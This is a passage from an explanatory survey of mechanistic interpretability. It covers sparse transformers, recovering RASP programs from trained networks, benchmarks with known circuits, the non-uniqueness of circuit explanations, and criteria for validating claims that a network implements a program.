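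So they also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to close with the other mark. Because the sparse model had learned to match the ordinary one, this shows that the ordinary model has a usable direction for the type of mark, but not that the rest of the circuit is the same in both models.

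### Reading single weights

A circuit explains what a weight does in one task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a single weight has one describable role across all kinds of text. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "after a verb of speech".

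To test a rule, they removed the weight, restored it only where the rule applied, and measured how much of the increase in error this reversed. They then did the same for the places where the rule did not apply. Suppose removing the weight raises the model's error from 2.00 to 2.10. If restoring it where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.02, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error only to 2.09, those places account for 10%. The score is the smaller of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80, above the pass mark of 0.75. A rule also fails if it applies to more than half of all positions.

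| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, ordinary | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two models trained on simple stories give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture, and between them sparsity raised the reliable share about sixfold. Pythia's share dropped from 12.0% to 0.4% because nearly all the rules that seemed to fit its weights failed on fresh text, which shows that explanations can seem to fit and still be unreliable. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights have no reliable short description of this kind.

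### Sparse parts inside ordinary models

In August 2026, Yan, Huang and colleagues described a way to get sparse connections from a trained model in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This creates a new set of units between A and B, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs.

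This method can reveal a simple part within a dense matrix. Suppose 10 inputs affect 10 outputs only through their total. The ordinary matrix has 100 nonzero weights, and every input seems to connect to every output. In the factored version, one unit adds up the inputs and passes the total to each output, so the interface is a single number and there are 10 + 10 = 20 connections.

The method chooses A and B to reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of real activations. It reached the same accuracy as competing methods with less than 1% of the data. In models from GPT-2 to Qwen3.5-27B, its circuits for tasks such as choosing the right pronoun generally needed fewer connections than those found by competing methods. The researchers replaced only one matrix at a time in the larger models, but in GPT-2 they replaced all 48 attention and weighted-sum matrices, after training the nonzero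 values some more.

Exact factorisations without sparsity did not give the same advantage, so the smaller circuits depend on sparse connections and not merely on rewriting a matrix as a product.

### Missing modules or a hidden basis

An ordinary network might have no modules, or it might have modules that don't match up with separate groups of neurons. For example, a layer might triple one quantity and leave another unchanged. If each quantity has its own neuron, the weight matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), and the two quantities have no connections between them. If the network represents the same quantities along axes turned by 45°, which researchers call a different basis, the rows become (2, 1) and (1, 2). Each input neuron now affects both output neurons, so a clustering score would show no separate parts, although the computation is the same.

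The informal essay *A framing for interpretability* predicts that trained networks will turn out fairly modular and compressible, because the world has separable parts and because gradient descent should learn a solution more easily in pieces that each reduce the error. Neither reason rules out a network having several copies of the same piece.

Most of the evidence fits both views. Individual weights in ordinary models are almost never readable, but that would be true whether a network had no parts or had parts in another basis. The factored matrices make the circuits of finished models smaller, which favours hidden structure. But a fractured network could also have a small circuit for each task, such as one for adding pencils and a separate one for adding chickens.

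A test of reuse could show whether a network has one shared part or several separate copies. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) treats success on a task and reuse of a representation as separate claims that need separate experiments. Researchers could find a candidate adder using only addition questions about pencils, then alter it so that every total comes out one too high. If the model has one adder, totals of chickens and prices should also rise by one, while its answers about grammar and geography stay the same. If the chicken totals don't change, and disabling a different set of components makes them wrong without affecting the pencil totals, the model has two adders. That would be stronger evidence of fracture than a failed search for modules, which might have failed only because it used the wrong basis.

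The researchers would have to choose the candidate part before looking at the other tasks. They should also run the same search on a network with shuffled weights, since a flexible enough method can find apparent parts even where none exist.

Anthropic's experiment with three languages comes closest to this test. Features from an English prompt also changed the operation in French and Chinese, so at least one part of Claude 3.5 Haiku is used in several contexts. GPT-3's trouble with chickens suggests a lack of reuse, but this evidence comes only from the model's outputs. A large model may well have shared parts for common operations and separate, overlapping mechanisms for rarer ones. If so, the test would give different results for different functions.

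## Recovering programs from networks, and testing the methods on known machines

A method that finds parts in a neural network is easier to trust if it also finds the right parts in a machine that people already understand. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested standard neuroscience methods this way by applying them to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64.

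### A microprocessor studied like a brain

An earlier project had photographed the chip and worked out its wiring, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 of its main transistors. They had the simulated chip start three video games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) and treated each game as a behaviour, like the behaviour of a laboratory animal.

First they ablated the transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether the chip still drew the first frame of each game:

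| Effect of the ablation | Transistors |
|---|---|
| No game fails | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.) The chip's transistors belong to general-purpose circuits such as full adders, and none is specific to Donkey Kong. A game presumably fails only if it needs the damaged circuit while starting up. A neuroscientist might wrongly conclude from these failures that 186 transistors specialise in a particular game.

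Neuroscientists also measure a neuron's tuning, which is how its activity varies with something the animal sees. Jonas and Kording measured how often each transistor switched on at different brightness levels of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they show has a direct role in setting it. Transistor activity and pixel brightness probably both changed as the game moved from one stage to the next.

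An analysis of the wiring around three registers, which store one byte each, sorted the transistors into types. Some types held a stored state, others inverted signals, and another controlled access to the registers. These differences are real, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the grouping fell far short of explaining how the processor works.

Another method tests whether past activity in one region helps to predict activity in another. It correctly linked the registers to the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but when the chip ran Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Jonas and Kording also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six signals. Some of these followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for reading and writing memory. These matches were accurate but explained little about how the chip processes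 information.

Most of these measurements were sound. The mistakes came from treating a transistor's effect on a game, or its correlation with a pixel, as the transistor's function.

### Whether full access solves the problem

AI researchers have full access to their networks, unlike neuroscientists studying a brain, but full access is not always enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording had it for their simulated chip, and it didn't help them much. The person who solved Jane Street's MD5 network had it too, but he made his main progress by guessing what the network was for.

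The choice of experiment matters more. Jonas and Kording write that their ablations would have meant more if they had controlled exactly what code the chip ran. Suppose the chip only computed 5 + 3 and then 5 + 2. Copying the voltage on one wire from the first run into the second would show whether that wire carries information about the difference. Activation patching applies the same test to a network. Jonas and Kording also point out that anyone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

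Studies of neural networks often use controlled comparisons of this kind, but they also use weaker methods. One is to label a neuron by the texts that activate it most, which is essentially measuring its tuning.

Even a correct-looking result may have nothing to do with what the network learned. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, trained small transformers on sequences from a process that moves between four hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. He sorted the transformers' activations into four clusters and compared the moves between clusters with the true probabilities of moving between states. The table shows the error, which is 0 for a perfect match:

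| How clearly symbols reveal the state | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| Moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| Barely | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

Only the middle row gives evidence that training improved the match. In the first row, the trained transformers' error is far below that of shuffled labels, but this doesn't show that they learned the hidden process, because transformers with random weights do almost as well. Even without training, their activations reflect the visible symbols.

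### A programming language for transformers

To test methods on transformers with known workings, researchers need a way to design them. *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. It has three main kinds of instruction:

- *select* compares positions and marks which ones each position should attend to, like an attention pattern.
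- *aggregate* averages the values at the marked positions, like the output of attention.
- Element-wise operations work on each position separately, like the blocks of weighted-sum units.

This program reverses a text:

```
flip    = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

The first line makes each position select the one whose index equals length − index − 1. The second line fetches the token there. With the input "hey", the length is 3:

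| Index | Token | Position selected | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | h | 2 | y |
| 1 | e | 1 | e |
| 2 | y | 0 | h |

A transformer isn't given the length of its input, so it has to compute it. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes how one layer does this. Every position attends equally to all positions and averages a signal that is 1 at index 0 and 0 elsewhere. The average is the reciprocal of the length, so for five tokens it is 0.2, and 1/0.2 = 5. A later layer then reverses the input.

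This step is an analogue measurement, although the program looks purely symbolic. The average is 0.0100 for 100 tokens and 0.0099 for 101, so longer texts require more precision.

### Compiled networks as known answers

*Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. A compiled network has source code, so researchers can run a circuit-finding method on the network and check the result against the code.

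In compiled networks, particular entries in the vectors stand for particular values of the program's variables, whereas trained networks often mix features across neurons. A method that works on compiled networks could therefore fail on trained ones. *Tracr* also lists limits on what the programs can express and on how efficient and realistic the compiled networks are.

InterpBench, a set of test cases from 2024, tries to close this gap. It trains a new transformer to imitate the compiled one, so that swapping an internal signal between two inputs changes the output as it would in the program. The resulting weights look more like those of an ordinary network, but the circuit is still known.

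Tan, Maynard and colleagues extended this benchmark in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (November 2026). They put 30 more compiled programs through the same training, and only 8 of the resulting networks passed their check. They then used 16 networks to test two new ways of finding circuits. One uses networks with known circuits to learn what a circuit's connections tend to look like. The other learns which connections it can replace with signals from a corrupted prompt while preserving the output.

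Both methods rank all connections by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so a random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The median scores were 0.946 and 0.950, which are competitive with existing methods.

Such scores are less impressive than they look when circuits are small. If 20 of 1,000 connections belong to the circuit, a score of 0.95 means that about 49 of the other 980 rank above a typical correct one, more than twice as many as the circuit contains.

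Tan and colleagues note that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for an ordinary trained transformer, so researchers cannot compare a proposed circuit with a known answer. They instead check whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a circuit-analysis toolkit, warns that the type of ablation affects the result and can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

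### A program that survives only on familiar inputs

Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025), in *Tracr-Injection*, tried to put known programs into an existing language model, GPT-2-large. They trained it to do tasks and also to make a linear readout of its activations match the variables of compiled programs. The comparison model learned the same tasks without having to match any variables.

| Task and test | With the program's variables | Ordinary training |
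|---|---|---|
| Bracket matching, familiar examples | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| Bracket matching, three times as long | 98.5% | 88.6% |
| Addition, familiar examples | 95.0% | 99.7% |
| Addition, cascading carries | 47.8% | 49.1% |
| Addition, four-digit numbers | 0.9% | 6.6% |
| Counting letters, familiar examples | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Counting letters, three times as long | 2.8% | 3.5% |

The variables were readable, and the model used them, since noise in their directions hurt performance much more than noise in random directions. But only bracket matching carried over well to unfamiliar inputs. Some tests went beyond what the original programs could do, so not every failure counts against the method. Still, a network can contain a program's variables and rely on them without following the program in general.

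Further training can also weaken the connection between a network and the algorithm that inspired it. In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026) distinguish interpreting an architecture from interpreting particular weights. A network whose layers copy the steps of an algorithm may keep that layout after training, while its new weights no longer clearly relate to the algorithm. Zhang and colleagues start from weights that implement a known method for classifying textures and limit how far training can move them. This should preserve some resemblance, but the result still needs checking because even a small change in weights can alter what a network computes.

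### Rewriting a trained transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers in the ordinary way and then tried to recover programs from them, the reverse of Tracr's approach.

The first step rewrites the whole transformer in a version of RASP that uses the same softmax attention. Each vector entering the first layer is the sum of a token part and a position part. An attention head compares pairs of these vectors, so its scores split into four tables: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each row or column of these tables stands for a token or a position, whereas the entries of the original vectors usually have no clear meaning. The method splits later layers in a similar way, with a separate variable for every path through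 the attention heads.

The rewriting is exact if each vector is rescaled by a fixed amount. Transformers normally rescale each vector by an amount that depends on its contents, so the method replaces this with a fixed rescaling. The method fails if the replacement changes the model's behaviour too much.

An exact translation is usually far too long to read. For the task of finding the most frequent character in a text, a one-layer model became a program of 56 lines and a four-layer model became one of 16,201,616 lines. The second step therefore simplifies the program:

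1. Give the program's parts adjustable gates, and train the gates to preserve the model's outputs while closing as many as possible. (In practice this happens in stages, so that nobody has to write out millions of lines.)
2. Replace learned functions with simple ones from a library, such as "pick the largest value", where this preserves the behaviour.
3. Replace the tables with standard ones where possible, such as "select the position just before this one".

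Pruning reduced both programs for finding the most frequent character to the same three lines. These lines average the tokens into a table of frequencies and output the character with the highest frequency.

### What a 90% match means

Huang and colleagues count a decompilation as successful if the program agrees with the model on at least 90% of inputs, and they keep the shortest program that passes. They compare the program's answers with the model's rather than the correct ones, so a faithful program should also reproduce the model's mistakes.

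For tasks with long answers, the program and the network must agree at every position that counted in training. If disagreements were independent and the two agreed 99.9% of the time at each of 100 positions, they would agree completely on only about 90% of inputs. For tasks with a one-token answer, such as finding the most frequent character, the same criterion allows them to disagree on one input in ten.

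### A recovered program for copying

One model learned to copy a sequence in which no token appears twice. Its program does the following at each position:

1. Look one position back and record the token there.
2. Find the earlier position whose recorded token matches the current token.
3. Output the token at that position.

Suppose the model has to copy 14, 23, 6, 9 and has already written 14 and 23. The current token is 23. In the original sequence, the token whose recorded predecessor is 23 is 6, so the program writes 6. Special rules for the marker tokens handle the start and end.

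If tokens repeat, the program finds several matches and cannot choose reliably between them. Researchers had already found the same pattern in language models and named it an induction head. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) includes a RASP program for the same copying task. Huang's method recovered the pattern automatically from the trained weights.

Another recovered program checks brackets nested up to four deep. It averages the tokens so far, which gives the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts the text. The marker occurs once, so its share works as a unit of measurement. The program allows another opening bracket if

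share of opening − share of closing < 4 × share of the marker.

After the marker, three opening brackets and one closing bracket, their shares are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5 respectively. The opening share minus the closing share is 2/5, which is less than 4/5, so another opening bracket is allowed. An engineer would probably use a counter that goes up and down by one, but this transformer compares averages, much like the bracket circuit in Gao's sparse model.

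### Which models yield programs

The 2023 paper's authors had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have short RASP programs. Huang and colleagues tested whether the models that generalise really contain such programs. They trained models on inputs of up to 50 tokens, tested them on up to 150, and kept the model that generalised best for each task:

| Tasks | Generalised | Of these, decompiled | Did not generalise | Of these, decompiled |
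|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

A formal language here is a set of strings that follow a fixed rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The three algorithmic failures were parity, copying with repeated tokens, and binary addition. The addition model got only half the answers right even at the lengths it was trained on, so it probably hadn't learned an adder that could be recovered.

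The link between generalising and containing a short program is strong but not exact. In five of the formal languages, the model generalised but needed the original rescaling of its vectors. Results also varied with the random starting weights. In one set of ten models, all generalised, and the method decompiled seven. In another set of ten, none generalised, but the method decompiled two.

Some of the failures also come from long test inputs, where a program has to match a model's erratic answers even if the model behaves simply on short inputs. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the first stage on six models that were nearly perfect at training lengths, using only those lengths. Three passed, but the other three still matched on almost no inputs, so at least some models get the right answers in a way that this method cannot express simply.

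Each of these transformers had at most four layers and learned a single task. A language model as a whole is unlikely to have a short program, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, but it might contain short programs for particular tasks. The induction heads in real models are some evidence that it does.

### Several programs for one network

Finding one program that fits a network does not rule out others. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this the identifiability problem, a term from statistics. The network they trained to compute XOR had only two hidden layers of three units, so they could check every possible circuit.

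They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly on their own. Each circuit's units could be interpreted as logic gates in 536 ways on average, giving about 45,500 interpretations in total. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with 159 different placements between them.

A network with just two ReLU units shows how such an ambiguity can arise:

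A = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), B = ReLU(1.5 − x₁ − x₂), output = 6 − 3A − 4B.

| Inputs | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

To interpret A as a gate, a researcher has to choose where 0 ends and 1 begins. With a cutoff of 0.5, A is OR. With a cutoff of 1.5, it is AND. In the same way, B can be either NAND or NOR. This gives two complete programs for XOR:

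- Output 1 if OR and NAND are both on.
- Output 1 if AND and NOR are both off.

Both fit every recorded activation. A digital chip does not have this ambiguity because its designers specify which voltages count as 0 and which as 1.

As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had only one interpretation. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates. A larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

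These totals exaggerate how much the explanations disagree. Two circuits count as different if one includes a single extra unit, and the same algorithm counts again if it fits elsewhere in the network. A function of two bits has only four possible inputs, which leaves few tests for ruling out wrong explanations. But the problem also occurs outside tiny logic networks. For example, the clock and pizza algorithms for modular addition have outputs similar enough that each fits the other fairly well.

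Méloux and colleagues suggest that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In their experiments, preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one explanation. They also suggest stricter tests that would account for the whole network, including the parts an explanation leaves out.

### Comparing networks without naming the program

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks use the same program, which is easier than identifying the program. Their method makes variants of each network by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. It then checks whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. If both networks use the same program, this should happen only about half the time, which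 gives a score near 1, while a score of 0 means it always happens.

The method was tested on six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list and two count duplicates. With 100 variants of each program, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while a sorting program paired with a counting program scored 0.01. The method therefore detected programs with similar approaches as well as identical programs.

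They then applied it to language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". The scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families were 0.92 and 0.73 (the paper doesn't make clear which family had which score), and the score between the families was 0.13. This agrees with earlier studies, which found different circuits in the two families.

A high score doesn't show what the shared program is. But researchers could compare a trained network with networks compiled from several candidate programs to see at least which candidate it resembles most. The method also depends on identifying the irrelevant components correctly.

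### Testing a program step by step

Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, set out conditions for saying that a program describes a network. A researcher first has to specify how to translate activations into the program's variables and back again. The program then has to pass four tests, each with a stated error rate:

| | One step at a time | All steps so far |
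|---|---|---|
| Compare internal values | Given the network's values before a step, does the program predict its values after it? | Starting from the input, does the program reach the same values as the network? |
| Replace part of the network | Does the output stay the same if the program performs one step? | Does it stay the same if the program performs every step up to that point? |

The right-hand column matters because errors can accumulate. If each of ten steps is correct 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten are correct only about 60% of the time. Palumbo and colleagues point out that the well-known study of modular addition by Nanda and colleagues presented the kind of evidence in the left-hand column but not the kind in the right.

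Replacement can also settle some ambiguities. In the two-unit XOR network, suppose each unit may send only two values, each halfway between the activations that a reading treats as the same:

| Inputs | Output with OR and NAND | Output with AND and NOR | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | −2.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 |

Both readings matched the recorded activations. When their values are put back into the network and outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the AND and NOR reading always gives the right answer, while the OR and NAND reading always gives the wrong one.

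Palumbo and colleagues applied their tests to the modular addition network and to a transformer they had trained on a logic puzzle. The puzzle gives ten conditions on five true-or-false variables, such as "x₀ or not x₁", and asks whether all ten can be true at once. The transformer's early layers identify the conditions, and its later layers try different assignments of true and false. This is feasible because five variables have only 32 possible assignments, but computer scientists know much more efficient methods for larger puzzles. A network can therefore follow a recognisable program that differs from the one an engineer would choose.

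### What a sound claim must show

A claim that a network implements a particular program needs more than a good match between their outputs. It should meet these conditions:

1. **A complete program.** The claim specifies every step, how each variable appears in the activations, and which inputs the program covers.
2. **Agreement on difficult inputs.** The tests include longer inputs, rare cases and cases where the program predicts a mistake. If 1,000 random tests produce no disagreement, the true rate is probably below 0.4%, but that could still hide a failure on every long chain of carries.
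3. **Agreement inside the network.** The program predicts the intermediate values, both step by step and in sequence.
4. **Successful replacement.** The network still gives the same answers when the program's values replace its own, and the result doesn't depend on one type of ablation.
5. **Controls.** The same search finds no equally good program in an untrained network or one with shuffled weights.
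6. **Rival programs.** Plausible alternatives fail at least one of these tests. If some pass, the claim covers only what they have in common.

A method should also have recovered the right answer from networks with known programs, preferably ones that resemble trained networks.

Huang's small transformers meet several of these conditions. The programs recovered from them are explicit, work on inputs of different lengths, and reproduce the models' answers after most of the computation has been removed. However, the study did not search systematically for rival programs, and different random starts sometimes led to different programs for the same task. The circuit tracings of large language models meet fewer conditions. Replacing Texas with California in Claude 3.5 Haiku was a successful test of one step, but the graph behind it describes a single prompt, not a program that covers every state.
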